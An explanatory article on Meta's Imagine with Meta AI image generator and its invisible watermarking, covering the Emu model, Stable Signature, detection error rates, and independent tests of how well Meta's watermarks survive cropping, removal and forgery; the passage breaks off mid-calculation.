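# Imagine with Meta AI and Its Invisible Watermarking

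## The December 2023 launch and the marks on the images

Imagine with Meta AI was a free website that turned written descriptions into pictures. Meta opened it at imagine.meta.com on 6 December 2023 for users in the United States. The pictures carried a small visible mark in one corner, and Meta said it would soon add an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that matching software can detect. Such marks help people and platforms tell AI-generated pictures from photographs after the pictures have left the site where they were made.

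Meta had added an "imagine" feature to Meta AI, its chat assistant, in autumn 2023, and people used it inside the company's messaging apps. In *What's New Across Our AI Experiences* (2023), Meta presented the website as a standalone version for "creative hobbyists". The site had little more than a text box and a button. Each prompt produced four pictures, as Engadget reported in *Meta's AI image generator is available as a standalone website*, and users had to log in with a Meta account. RetailWire reported that the pictures were 1280 by 1280 pixels and downloaded as JPEGs. VentureBeat asked for other shapes and got squares every time.

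### Emu, the model behind the site

The pictures came from Emu, Meta's image model. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Emu* as a latent diffusion model, which means that it does most of its work on a compressed version of a picture and produces pixels only at the end. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore pictures, shrinks a training picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels to a grid of 128 by 128 points with 16 numbers at each point, about a twelfth of the original data. Earlier models commonly kept four numbers per point, and the Meta team found that this lost fine detail. A second network, with 2.8 billion adjustable parameters, learns to remove random noise from these grids, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes it in steps while following the user's text, and passes the result to the decoder, the half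 of the autoencoder that turns the grid into pixels. A developer can build a watermark into that decoder or stamp it on the finished picture.

Meta trained Emu in two stages. The first used 1.1 billion pictures with captions, and the second, called quality-tuning, used 2,000. Software filters cut a pool of billions of pictures to 200,000, annotators cut those to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography picked the final set for its composition, lighting and colour. Raters preferred the look of the tuned model's pictures to the untuned model's 82.9% of the time on one collection of prompts and 91.2% on another. Tuning on just 100 pictures raised Emu's win rate against SDXL, a leading public model of the time, from 24.8% to 60.3%. These are Meta's own tests, and Dai and colleagues concede that judgements of beauty are subjective and noisy. VentureBeat was less impressed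 after a short and, by its own account, unscientific trial of the website. Realistic people appeared only occasionally, and some had "melted" body parts.

Meta trained Emu on Facebook and Instagram users' public photos, but nobody outside the company knows what share of the 1.1 billion training pictures they made up. Mike Clark, a product director at Meta, wrote in *Privacy Matters* (Clark, 2023) that the data behind the AI features announced at Meta's Connect event included public Facebook and Instagram posts and photos, along with licensed data and other public material from the web. Meta (2023) confirmed in its summary of the event that Emu was one of the models behind those features. One of the filters for Emu's tuning set was the number of likes a picture had received, which also suggests that users' photos were included. Press coverage often got the origin of the pictures slightly wrong.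 VentureBeat wrote that all 1.1 billion were photos by Facebook and Instagram users and that the Emu paper disclosed this, but Dai and colleagues mention only a "large internal pre-training dataset".

Emu, as described in Dai and colleagues' paper, produces images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, but the website delivered larger ones. Meta may have enlarged them in a further step or used a later version of the model. The paper is therefore a good guide to the kind of system behind Imagine, but less reliable on the exact steps each image went through, including when the watermark was added.

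### What Meta announced about the watermark

Five sentences of the December announcement deal with the invisible watermark. Apart from the timing, they make five claims.

Meta said that it applies the watermark with a deep learning model. Older methods follow a fixed rule. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) gives the simplest example, which hides information in the least significant bit of each pixel. A colour value is usually a number from 0 to 255, and changing its last binary digit moves it by one step, which is too little for anyone to notice. JPEG compression routinely shifts values by more than that, so the mark does not last. Sturdier rules hide the signal in broader patterns across the picture but take more computation. With deep learning, a network learns from many training examples which small changes to make. Meta's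 description leaves unclear where in the process this happens. It could refer to a separate network that alters finished pictures, or to Stable Signature, a method that researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published in 2023, in which the generator's own decoder adds the mark.

Meta also claimed that the watermark is imperceptible to the human eye. This is plausible for a single picture viewed at normal size, but Meta gave no measurement of how much the watermark changes the pixels. Such a measurement would be useful because a fainter pattern is generally harder to recover after an image is edited.

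Meta also said that a "corresponding model" can detect the watermark. A detector for another company's watermark won't find it, and whoever holds the right detector decides who can check an image for it.

Meta called the watermark resilient to common manipulations and named cropping, colour changes such as brightness and contrast, and screenshots. It did not say how much cropping or colour change the watermark could withstand. A watermark that survives having a thin strip trimmed from one edge of the image can easily be lost when a single face is cut out. "Common" manipulations are also those people make for ordinary reasons, and Meta claimed nothing about deliberate attempts to destroy the watermark.

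Finally, Meta said it aimed to bring invisible watermarking to "many" of its products with AI-generated images "in the future", but it named no products and set no date.

Meta's announcement left out details that outsiders needed to judge its claims. It did not identify the watermarking method or how much information the watermark holds, so a reader cannot tell whether the watermark means only "made by Meta's AI" or also records, for instance, an account or a date. It also did not give the rate at which the detector misses a marked picture after editing, or the rate at which it reports a mark in a picture that has none. The second, the false positive rate, becomes serious at the scale of a social network. A detector that wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand would flag a hundred thousand out of a hundred million genuine photographs. Meta published no test report with the announcement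 and offered the public no detector.

According to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), Meta has not publicly documented the watermarking schemes it applies to images and video in its products. The paper's tests therefore use one of Meta's openly released methods as a stand-in. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who surveyed 50 image generators, also found that Meta does not share the model that detects its watermark.

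Companies have a good reason to keep a detector private, because anyone with a copy can edit a marked picture a little at a time, checking after each change, until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Some detectors are public all the same. Rijsbosch and colleagues list Stability AI and Black Forest Labs among developers whose watermarks come from an open-source library that includes the decoder. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) is therefore too sweeping when it states that all known industry watermarks restrict detection to trusted users for this sort of reason. A company can also keep its detector private and still publish the error rates. When Meta opened a web-based checker in July 2026, it worked only for pictures from a newer model, Muse Image, as Engadget reported in *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*,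 so people could not use it to look for the older watermark in Imagine pictures from the winter of 2023.

### Three marks and how each comes off

By early 2024 Meta was describing three kinds of mark on its AI images: a visible mark, provenance metadata and an invisible watermark. People often call all three watermarks. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) object to this in *AI Watermarking* and reserve the word for patterns embedded in the content itself, which excludes metadata. The distinction matters in practice because what removes a mark depends on where it is.

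The visible mark was a small logo with the words "Imagined with AI". RetailWire, Engadget and Gizmodo all placed it in the lower left corner. VentureBeat described a mark in the lower right that read "Imagine", and in 2026 Engadget also mentioned a logo at the bottom right on some earlier versions of Meta AI, so the design may have varied. It is the only one of the three marks that people can see when they look at the picture. It is also the easiest to remove, because cropping a strip off the bottom is enough. Clark promised visible marks on photorealistic images, and the December announcement referred to "many images", so Meta did not claim that every AI picture from its tools had one.

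Provenance metadata is text in an image file, separate from the pixels, that records how the picture was made. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains a common format whose Digital Source Type field has a standard value for AI output, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". In February 2024, IPTC used a public metadata viewer to check an Imagine picture of a robot penguin painting its own portrait, and found that the field had this value. This is the strongest outside evidence about any hidden mark on Imagine's pictures, and anyone with an original file could repeat the check.

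The text can be lost even when the pixels are kept. A screenshot saves only what was on the screen. Some programs drop the metadata fields when they save a new copy, and anyone can delete or rewrite them. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. IPTC pointed out that uploading to Facebook was one of the main ways pictures lost their metadata, and asked Meta to stop removing it.

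A stricter form of metadata makes rewriting detectable. Under a standard run by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, the maker of a picture attaches a cryptographically signed record called Content Credentials. Anyone can verify the signature, which proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes this as assurance that the signed information is accurate, but that is true only as far as the signer is honest. A user can still strip the whole record before posting, and the picture then looks the same as one that never had credentials.

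Imagine's pictures probably did not have signed credentials at this stage. Meta's December announcement did not mention metadata, and IPTC's report on the penguin picture covers only the unsigned field. Two years later Meta AI was still using that field to signal AI-generated content, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

The invisible watermark is meant to survive both screenshots and cropping. A screenshot copies the pixels, including the pattern in them, and if the pattern runs across the whole picture, a crop leaves part of it for the detector. How much must remain has to be measured. *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale*, a later paper by Meta staff (Hilbert, Greene and colleagues, 2025), lists the "imperfect robustness of watermarks" among the company's main difficulties, along with the fragility of metadata.

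Unlike the other two marks, the watermark is useless to anyone without the detector. In *Labeling AI-Generated Images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2024), Meta argued that using watermarks and metadata together makes the hidden marks more robust and helps other platforms identify the pictures. The point about robustness is fair, but other platforms can read IPTC metadata with free software, while they can read the watermark only if Meta gives them the detector. Once the metadata is gone, the watermark helps only Meta and anyone it gives the detector to.

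### When the watermark arrived

Imagine did not yet have the invisible watermark on launch day. Meta wrote that it would add it "in the coming weeks", and a spokesperson repeated this in an email to VentureBeat. Reuters, in *Meta to introduce watermarking feature for some AI products* (2023), and Engadget correctly reported it as a plan. Gizmodo wrongly reported that the images already had an invisible watermark as well as the visible one, so a reader who relies on that article will date the invisible watermark to 6 December.

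The next firm date is 6 February 2024, when Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in the post on labelling that Meta was putting visible marks, invisible watermarks and metadata on photorealistic images from its Meta AI feature. Meta had moved from the future tense to the present. Clegg did not mention the Imagine website by name, but IPTC took the passage to cover it and illustrated its report with the penguin picture.

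Meta appears to have published nothing between 6 December and 6 February that says what day watermarking began. Its 12 December update to the December announcement added only news about its smart glasses. The record therefore supports only a start sometime in those two months, and even this relies on Meta's word. IPTC could check the metadata itself because the viewer is public, but it had no comparable tool for the watermark.

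Imagine pictures downloaded in the first days after launch will have no invisible watermark, since Meta could not add one to copies on users' computers. If Meta's detector found no watermark in a picture from December 2023, that would be weak evidence that the picture came from somewhere else.

The website did not last long as a separate product. On 18 April 2024 Meta opened meta.ai, a site for its chat assistant, and announced in *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024) that a faster version of Imagine would run there, generating the picture while the user typed. Tom's Guide, in *Meta’s Imagine AI image generator just got a big GIF upgrade*, described the generator as "bundled" into the chatbot, and a reader complained in a comment that the old site could no longer be reached. Meta seems never to have announced a closure, so it is uncertain when imagine.meta.com stopped working. In its help pages,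 Meta still advises people who want a picture to begin their prompt with the word "imagine".

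## How Meta's invisible watermarking works

Meta could have added the watermark it announced in December 2023 to finished pictures or built it into the generator's decoder. In the first design, called post-hoc watermarking, an embedder network changes the pixels slightly to hide a short binary message, and an extractor network reads the message back. Stable Signature, which Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues introduced in *The Stable Signature* (2023), builds the watermark into the decoder.

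Meta does not appear to have said which watermarking design Imagine used. Pierre Fernandez, the first author of the Stable Signature paper, also worked on Imagine's watermarking. Fernandez's CV lists Stable Signature under published research and "watermarking for Meta Imagine" under internal work. This hints at two different systems, but the CV does not name the method behind Imagine, and the same work could appear under both headings. Two months before the website opened, Meta wrote in the blog post *Stable Signature* (2023) that it was "exploring" how the research could be used in its own models. In its February 2024 post on labelling, Meta still described Stable Signature as a technology in development, although by then it said it was already watermarking its pictures. Fábrega and colleagues note that Meta has published several watermarking schemes with code, but that it is unclear how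 closely these match the ones it uses.

The evidence slightly favors a post-hoc watermark. Stable Signature is still the best source on how such a system works, because its first stage trains an ordinary embedder and extractor, and the paper reports full test results. Those results come from a different Meta image model and don't measure the watermark in Imagine.

### Training the embedder and the extractor

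Fernandez and colleagues started from HiDDeN, a watermarking network from 2018. In each round of training, the embedder receives a picture and a random 48-bit message. It outputs a faint pattern the size of the picture, which the software multiplies by a fixed strength and adds to the pixels. The software then chooses at random whether to crop the picture, resize it or leave it unchanged, and half of the time it also applies JPEG compression. The extractor receives only the edited version and outputs 48 numbers, one for each bit. A positive number counts as a one and a negative number as a zero.

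A penalty called the message loss measures how far the extractor's output is from the true message. For each bit it is −log(p), where p is the probability the extractor assigns to the correct value, so a wrong answer given with high probability adds much more to the loss than one given with probability near one half. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the total, so the embedder learns to add patterns that survive editing and the extractor learns to find them. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors.

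Much of the watermark's resistance to editing comes from the random edits simulated during training, so it depends partly on which edits the developer includes. In a smaller experiment with 16-bit messages, the team trained one extractor with simulated edits and one without. After strong JPEG compression, the extractor trained with edits read 90% of the bits correctly, while the other read 50%, which is no better than guessing. For pictures rotated by 90 degrees, the figures were 99% and 56%. Both extractors read cropped pictures almost perfectly.

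Training a post-hoc system normally includes a second penalty for visible changes, and the company then keeps both the embedder, which marks pictures, and the extractor, which checks them. Fernandez and colleagues left out this penalty because they discard the embedder after training and keep only the extractor.

### Teaching the decoder to sign

In the second stage the team picks one fixed 48-bit message, the signature, and freezes the extractor. They compress a training picture into the small grid on which a latent diffusion model works, then turn the grid back into pixels twice, once with the original decoder and once with the copy they are training. Two penalties guide the copy:

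L = L_m + λ × L_i

The message loss, L_m, is small when the extractor reads the signature in the new picture. The image loss, L_i, is small when the new picture looks like the original decoder's version. The weight λ, 2 by default, balances the two. Raising it gives cleaner pictures but a weaker watermark.

This stage takes 100 rounds with four pictures each, or about a minute on a single graphics processor. The part of the model that follows the user's text and removes noise does not change. Afterwards the developer replaces the old decoder with the new one, and every picture the model generates then contains the signature.

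### What the authors measured

To test the result, Fernandez and colleagues trained ten decoders with different signatures, generated 1,000 pictures with each, edited them and counted the bits the extractor read correctly. The last column below gives their averages as bits out of 48.

| Edit | Bit accuracy | Average correct bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 47.5 |
| Text laid over the picture | 99% | 47.5 |
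| Saturation doubled | 99% | 47.5 |
| Sharpness doubled | 99% | 47.5 |
| Contrast doubled | 98% | 47.0 |
| Brightness doubled | 97% | 46.6 |
| Crop to 10% of the area | 95% | 45.6 |
| Median filter (a smoothing step) | 94% | 45.1 |
| Half cropped away, brightened and compressed | 92% | 44.2 |
| Resize to 70% of the area | 91% | 43.7 |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 88% | 42.2 |

When a crop removes nine tenths of the picture, the extractor still reads about 46 of the 48 bits correctly on average. The team cropped around the centre, but notes that a crop's content matters more than its position. Nobody can recover the signature from a crop of blue sky, because the decoder puts almost no signal into smooth areas. For the same reason, bit accuracy is below 100% even for unedited pictures.

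Compression and resizing did the most damage, and both are routine. Imagine's pictures reached users as JPEGs, so any watermark they had was compressed once before anyone edited them. The website's pictures were also larger than those in the Emu paper. If Meta enlarged them after decoding, a watermark added by the decoder would have had to survive the enlargement too, while a post-hoc embedder could have added one afterward.

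Bit accuracy was also lower when the generator filled in only part of an existing photograph. When only the replaced area was signed, accuracy was 89% before further editing and 76% after a crop.

Image quality is harder to sum up in one number. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two versions of a picture pixel by pixel and is higher when they are closer. Stable Signature scored about 30 decibels, a typical difference of eight steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. That is a lot for an invisible watermark, and the paper acknowledges that the score is a bit low. It argues that this matters little because outsiders never see the unwatermarked version, and because the decoder learned to place its changes in textured areas where the eye misses them. A second measure, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, barely changed.

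### From matching bits to a verdict

The extractor always outputs 48 bits, even for an image with no watermark, so the detector counts how many bits match the signature and flags the image if the count reaches a threshold t.

If an unmarked picture matches each bit by chance, like a coin toss, the number of matches X follows a binomial distribution with 48 trials and probability 1/2. The false positive rate is the chance of reaching the threshold anyway:

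FPR(t) = P(X ≥ t) = [C(48, t) + C(48, t+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2^48

Here C(48, t) is the number of ways to choose which t bits match. For t = 41 the top line comes to about 88 million and the bottom line to about 281 trillion, so the rate is about 3.1 in 10 million. For t = 40 it is about 1.7 in a million. Fernandez and colleagues wanted fewer than one false alarm in a million and so chose 41. (Their printed formula gives the chance of more than t matches, but the thresholds they report fit the rule used here.)

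On a platform that receives a billion unmarked pictures a day, a threshold of 41 would produce about 310 false alarms a day. The authors compare this kind of result with the best detector they knew of that doesn't need a watermark and instead looks for traces that generators leave behind. To catch half of all generated pictures, that detector wrongly flagged about one real picture in a hundred, which would be 10 million a day on the same platform.

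The detector requires 41 of 48 bits to match, or about 85%, so it misses watermarked pictures whose bit accuracy falls below that after editing. A picture with 40 correct bits counts as unmarked, although so many matches would almost never happen by chance. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch that picture but make false alarms about five times as common.

Some pictures can go undetected even when the average share of correct bits is above the 85% threshold. Under strong JPEG compression, the average is 42.2 correct bits, barely above the threshold. If each bit had an independent 88% chance of being right, about one picture in five would still fall short. The paper's test with a limit of one false alarm in a billion required 44 matches. The detector found 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of those cropped to a tenth, and 65% of those that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. With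 a limit of one in a million, it found more than 90% of the heavily cropped pictures.

These false positive rates assume that the bits behave like independent, fair coin flips, and at first they did not. On unmarked pictures, one of the extractor's bits was a one 95% of the time, so any signature with a one in that position would almost always match there. Correlated bits are just as harmful. If the 48 comparisons came in 24 pairs that always succeeded or failed together, 41 matches would take only 21 successful pairs. The false positive rate would then be about 1.4 in 10,000, more than 400 times the figure from the formula.

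Fernandez and colleagues added a final layer to the extractor to remove the average bias and the correlations between bits, a standard technique called whitening. This helped, but the most biased bit still came out the same way 68% of the time. So they also checked the formula against 1.4 million real photographs and ten signatures. The measured rate closely matched the predicted one and was slightly lower at the strictest thresholds. Anyone who trains a new extractor has to repeat this check, because without it the small predicted rates aren't believable.

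The same test can identify who made a picture if each user has a decoder with a different signature. The detector compares the picture with every user's signature. Each comparison is another chance of a false match, so with 1,000 users the threshold rises from 41 to 44. With 100,000 users, the test still identified the right one for 98% of unedited pictures, but for only 40% after the combined edit.

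### Released models and hosted services

Stable Signature builds the watermark into the decoder, so people who download the model can't turn it off by disabling a line of code. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator with public code, came with a post-hoc watermark that users could turn off this way. The doctoral thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) gives this weakness as the main reason to mark the model itself before release. Common ways of customising a model, such as teaching it to draw a particular dog, don't change the decoder, so the signature remains.

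Users who have the model can try to remove the watermark by retraining its decoder. When Fernandez and colleagues tried this, the pictures deteriorated before the watermark disappeared, but *Stable Signature is Unstable*, a 2024 paper, describes a way to remove the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues also found an easier attack on single pictures. Passing a picture through the generator's original, unwatermarked autoencoder erased the watermark with little visible harm. They call access to this autoencoder a strong assumption, since a developer need not release it. But the one in their experiments was public and already used by open models, so an attacker could have downloaded it.

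Meta ran Imagine's model on its own computers and sent users only the finished file, so users could not edit the code to skip the watermarking step. That removes the main reason to prefer Stable Signature. Its remaining advantages are that it is slightly faster, by about a tenth of a second per picture compared with a HiDDeN embedder in the Stable Signature paper's tests, and that it perhaps produces fewer visible flaws.

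A post-hoc embedder also suits a company like Meta for practical reasons. It can write a different message into every picture, such as a date or an account number, while a Stable Signature decoder always writes the same one. It also keeps working when the company replaces its image model. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance*, Fernandez observes that invisible watermarks in commercial use are post-hoc "almost all the time", except for text. This is partly because the people who build generators do not like others changing them, and any watermark inside the model has to be redone after each update. Meta also makes devices that take photographs, and those photographs need a post-hoc watermark anyway. Google also chose a post-hoc watermark, which *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes as working on finished pictures from any model.

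A post-hoc watermark is therefore the better guess for Imagine, though this guess about a 2023 product is based largely on how companies worked in 2026.

### Meta's later methods

Meta has since collected its watermarking research in an open suite called Meta Seal, with code and trained models under a permissive licence. The suite covers pictures, video, audio and text, and includes both designs. It contains Stable Signature and a newer, related method called Dist Seal. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues designed Dist Seal to add the watermark to the compressed grid instead of the pixels, which they found 20 times faster. The method then trains the generator to produce the watermarked version by itself. Content Seal, Meta's watermark for its 2026 image model, is separate and proprietary.

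The suite's main tool for pictures is post-hoc, meaning it adds the watermark after the picture is made. Meta's paper *Pixel Seal* (2025) attributes visible flaws in earlier watermarks to the image loss, because the standard formulas for it approximate human vision poorly. Its method replaces that loss with a third network, which learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones while the embedder learns to fool it. The embedder works on a small copy of the picture, 256 pixels on each side. The software then enlarges the resulting pattern to full size and weakens it wherever the eye would notice it. Fernandez's slides give an example with 256 bits and a PSNR of about 48 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of one step on the colour scale, compared with eight steps for Stable Signature.

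The longer message also lets the detector tolerate more bit errors. With 256 independent bits, a detector needs only about 167 matches, or 65%, to keep false alarms below one in a million, compared with 85% for 48 bits. Meta has not published a threshold for Pixel Seal, so *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* sets its own using the same binomial reasoning.

Publishing the extractor makes the watermark easier to remove and lets someone copy the message onto a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated. Fernandez's slides leave open whether a company can ever safely release the extractor it relies on.

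Meta's engineering post *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (November 2025) describes using such a system for video in production. Meta says it uses the watermarks to detect AI-generated clips, establish who posted a video first and identify the camera or software used to make it. The embedder runs as a filter inside the company's ordinary video-processing software, so the system is post-hoc.

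Meta first expected to need graphics processors. Ordinary processors took more than twice as long in early trials, but after tuning they came within 5% of the graphics processors' time for the whole job. The ordinary processors could also handle several videos at once without slowing down, so Meta chose them as the cheaper option.

File size was a bigger problem. Video compression saves space by discarding predictable detail, but a watermark adds detail that compression can't predict. In Meta's first version, marked videos needed about 20% more data for the same quality. The engineers reduced this increase by marking only selected frames, though they do not give the final figure. They also saw flaws in videos that had scored well on automatic quality measures, so they paid people to inspect the results while they adjusted the settings.

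Meta calls the finished system's accuracy "excellent" but gives no figures for it, such as bit accuracy or the rate of missed or wrongly flagged videos. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy Meta gave up to keep the watermark invisible and the files small.

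## How well the watermarks survive editing

Nobody outside Meta can test its 2023 claim that Imagine's watermark withstands common edits, because Meta has not released the detector. EBU Spotlight, a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, notes that Meta used its detection systems internally until it opened a public checker in summer 2026. The public checker reads a different watermark from the one in Imagine's images.

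Outsiders have been able to test two other Meta watermarks because Stable Signature has public code and Content Seal, which Meta introduced with its Muse Image model in July 2026, has the public checker. The results are only indirect evidence about Imagine, since Meta has not disclosed whether Imagine's watermark shares a design with either.

### Stable Signature after ordinary edits

Meta described Stable Signature as more resistant to editing than Fernandez and colleagues had found it to be. Meta wrote in its 2023 blog post on the method that the watermark will likely remain "no matter how a person transforms an image", but the researchers' detector, at its strictest setting, had missed the watermark in about a third of the pictures with combined edits.

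The technology news site NeuronFeed reports that the security researcher Neal Krawetz has since tested Stable Signature independently and found it less accurate than claimed. NeuronFeed's summary gives neither an error rate for Stable Signature nor the number of pictures tested, so it is weak evidence of how often the method fails or which edits make it fail.

The figures in the summary concern two watermarks that Krawetz had examined earlier. Google claimed that its SynthID detector catches 99.97% of marked pictures, but Krawetz found a rate closer to 95%. At 95%, the detector would miss 500 marked pictures in 10,000 instead of three. For Adobe's TrustMark, NeuronFeed compares a false positive rate of 10–20% with a claimed bit accuracy of 96%. These numbers measure different things, and both can be true. For example, an extractor might read all 48 bits of a marked picture's watermark correctly.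 If the detector flags any picture with at least 28 matching bits, it will still flag about 16% of unmarked pictures by chance. If it requires 41 matches, that rate falls to about three in ten million. A test of Stable Signature is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the threshold.

NeuronFeed also reports Krawetz's view that all three systems make the same "fundamental mistake", but doesn't say what the mistake is. It suggests that AI-based watermarks are inherently less reliable than older ones. Testing this requires comparing both kinds on the same pictures, with the same edits and false positive rate. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) notes that such comparisons are lacking and sets out to provide one.

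### Content Seal and the cropped pictures

Meta says the Content Seal watermark stays in place "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Engadget tried the checker on pictures made the same day, and the checker found the watermark in wholly generated pictures, edited ones and screenshots. The test was small because the reporter reached the site's daily limit after a handful of uploads.

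Reuters ran a larger test, which Vyas and Davis (2026) describe in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. The news agency generated 40 pictures with Muse Image and put each through the checker before and after cropping it to roughly a third to a half of its original size. The checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) of the cropped versions.

Forty pictures are enough to show that cropping matters. The test compared each picture with its own cropped copy, and all 22 misses were among the copies. If cropping made no difference, each miss would be equally likely to fall on an original or a copy, and the chance of all 22 falling on copies would be one in 2^22, or about one in four million.

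The size of the effect is much less certain. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n pictures is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.079

The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate on crops like these is roughly 40% to 70%, taking about two standard errors on each side. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 40% to 69%. The detector recognised all 40 originals, but it could plausibly do so even if it missed up to about 9% of uncropped pictures.

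These intervals account only for chance variation in which pictures Reuters generated, not for its choice of crops. The Reuters story gives no breakdown by crop size or position and leaves unclear whether "size" means area or side length. If Reuters kept a third to a half of the area, the checker failed on fairly moderate crops. If it cut both the width and the height to between a third and a half, only about 11% to 25% of the picture remained, which is close to the 10% crop in the Stable Signature tests.

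Meta replied that the checker was a preview, that the watermark should survive common edits, and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. This claim is narrower than the one on its website, which mentions cropping without stating a limit. It also depends on what counts as heavy. People often crop a widescreen picture to fill an upright phone screen, which keeps the full height but only 32% of the area.

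Cropping should weaken any watermark of this kind, because it leaves fewer pixels to carry the message and can shift or rescale the remaining pattern relative to what the extractor learned to read. The Stable Signature results show that developers can train for both problems. Meta has not published enough about Content Seal to explain why its checker did worse on what may have been milder crops. The company may have chosen a fainter pattern, a longer message or a stricter threshold.

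In a second test, the company AI or Not ran 205 AI-generated pictures through Meta's checker, both untouched and cropped. It reported that the tool detected 35%, apparently after cropping. That figure is compatible with Reuters' result, which corresponds to a detection rate of 45% with an interval of 31% to 60%. However, AI or Not sells a competing detector, so it has a commercial interest in a poor result for Meta, and its crops may have differed from Reuters'.

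Weak detectors are common in the industry. In August 2026, new laws in California and the European Union began to require public detection tools. That month, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on an evaluation of 13 companies, including Meta, by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the pictures its own generator had made.

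### What a negative result means

According to Meta's help text for the checker, as quoted by Engadget, a negative result makes it "unlikely" that someone made or edited the picture with the Meta AI app or meta.ai. That claim is reasonable for an uncropped picture from Muse Image but too strong for a cropped one.

Suppose a fact-checker has 200 cropped pictures, half of them from Muse Image. At the miss rate Reuters found, the watermark checker fails to recognise 55 of those 100. Assuming it raises no false alarms, it also returns a negative result for the other 100. Muse Image therefore made 55 of the 155 pictures with a negative result, so that result lowers the chance that a picture came from Muse Image from 50% to about 35%. This is some evidence against Muse Image as the source, but far from enough to call it "unlikely".

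The help text is also misleading for older pictures. When Engadget uploaded images from earlier chats with Meta AI, the checker could not tell whether Meta's AI had made them. Those images may still have had a watermark, because a checker built for Content Seal would miss an earlier watermark of a different design. An Imagine picture from 2024 can therefore get a negative result even with its watermark intact.

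Engadget asked the assistant in the Meta AI app about a picture that the web checker had just identified. The assistant answered that Meta AI does not automatically watermark images, which was wrong for that picture. Its answers are not evidence about older pictures either.

A positive result can mean that Meta AI generated the whole picture or only edited it, so a real photograph with a small AI retouch can get the same result as an invented scene. Every picture in the Reuters test came from Muse Image, so the test could not measure how often the checker wrongly flags ordinary photographs.

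People are using the checker despite these limits. Tom's Guide's *Is that image real?*, published on 18 October 2026, presents it as a way to verify Meta AI images in four steps. The article's introduction describes it as a tool that checks whether files "have been created or edited with AI", which is too broad because a picture from another company's generator will normally also get a negative result.

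### Deliberate removal

Gesny and Giboulot assess robustness, or whether a watermark survives common edits such as cropping a picture to fit a screen, separately from security, or whether it resists an attacker. An attacker who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph can look for whatever change destroys the watermark with the least visible damage. The researchers hold that in real use both robustness and security matter more than an extremely low false positive rate. That is debatable for a social network, where even a low rate produces many false alarms.

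The attack in *Stable Signature is Unstable* removes the watermark from everything an image model generates while preserving image quality, but the attacker needs a copy of the model. The finding therefore does not apply directly to Imagine, which ran on Meta's servers.

Attacks on finished pictures are more relevant to Imagine, since they require only the file. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built a tool that removes watermarks without knowing how they work or whether a picture has one. One university article on the research puts the success rate at more than 50% across different AI models, including those marked with SynthID and Stable Signature. Another, *Watermarks cannot defend against deepfakes* (2025), presents the tool as proof that any watermark on an AI image can be removed. A method that may fail on a large share of pictures does not prove that, although an attacker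 with many pictures to choose from may need only one success. The work dates from 2025, a year before Content Seal appeared, so it did not test Meta's current watermark.

A public checker creates a further risk because attackers can use it to test whether they have removed a watermark. Meta's checker has a daily limit, which puzzled Engadget. Meta may have set the limit partly to slow down anyone testing many versions of the same picture, but it also slows down journalists who have many pictures to check.

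### Forged marks

An attacker can also add a watermark to a genuine photograph, for instance to discredit a real picture of a crime or a politician. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says a watermark should be unforgeable, meaning that only the operator of the AI model should be able to produce marked content.

The false positive rates in the research papers do not cover this risk, because they count only chance matches.

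*Security vulnerability in AI image recognition*, from the CASA research centre at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, reports that a team there could transfer "semantic" watermarks onto any real image. Developers place these marks in the random noise from which a picture is generated, whereas Stable Signature works in the decoder. The result shows that forgery is a practical problem for semantic watermarks, but it is not evidence that anyone can forge Meta's.

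### Whether partial detection is worth having

According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, University of Maryland computer scientist Soheil Feizi and coauthors examined how easily attackers can evade watermarks, which Feizi calls "washing out" the mark, and how they can add watermarks to pictures made by people.

Siwei Lyu, who researches image forensics at the State University of New York at Buffalo, told Vyas and Davis that watermarks in general can be highly effective while they remain intact, but that cropping, resizing, heavy compression or editing may weaken them, depending on the design. This explains how a failure like the one Reuters found can happen, but Lyu had not evaluated Meta's checker and so could not confirm it.

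Sarah Barrington, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the same reporters a more favourable view. Barrington compared watermarking to other security measures that are useful but imperfect, and said that catching even 90% of cases would be "a great leap from 0". The 90% was an illustration, not a measure of Content Seal's performance.

Whether Content Seal could reach that level depends on how often people crop the pictures. If c is the share of Muse Image pictures that people crop as Reuters did, and the checker recognises all the others, then

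share caught = 1 − 0.55 × c

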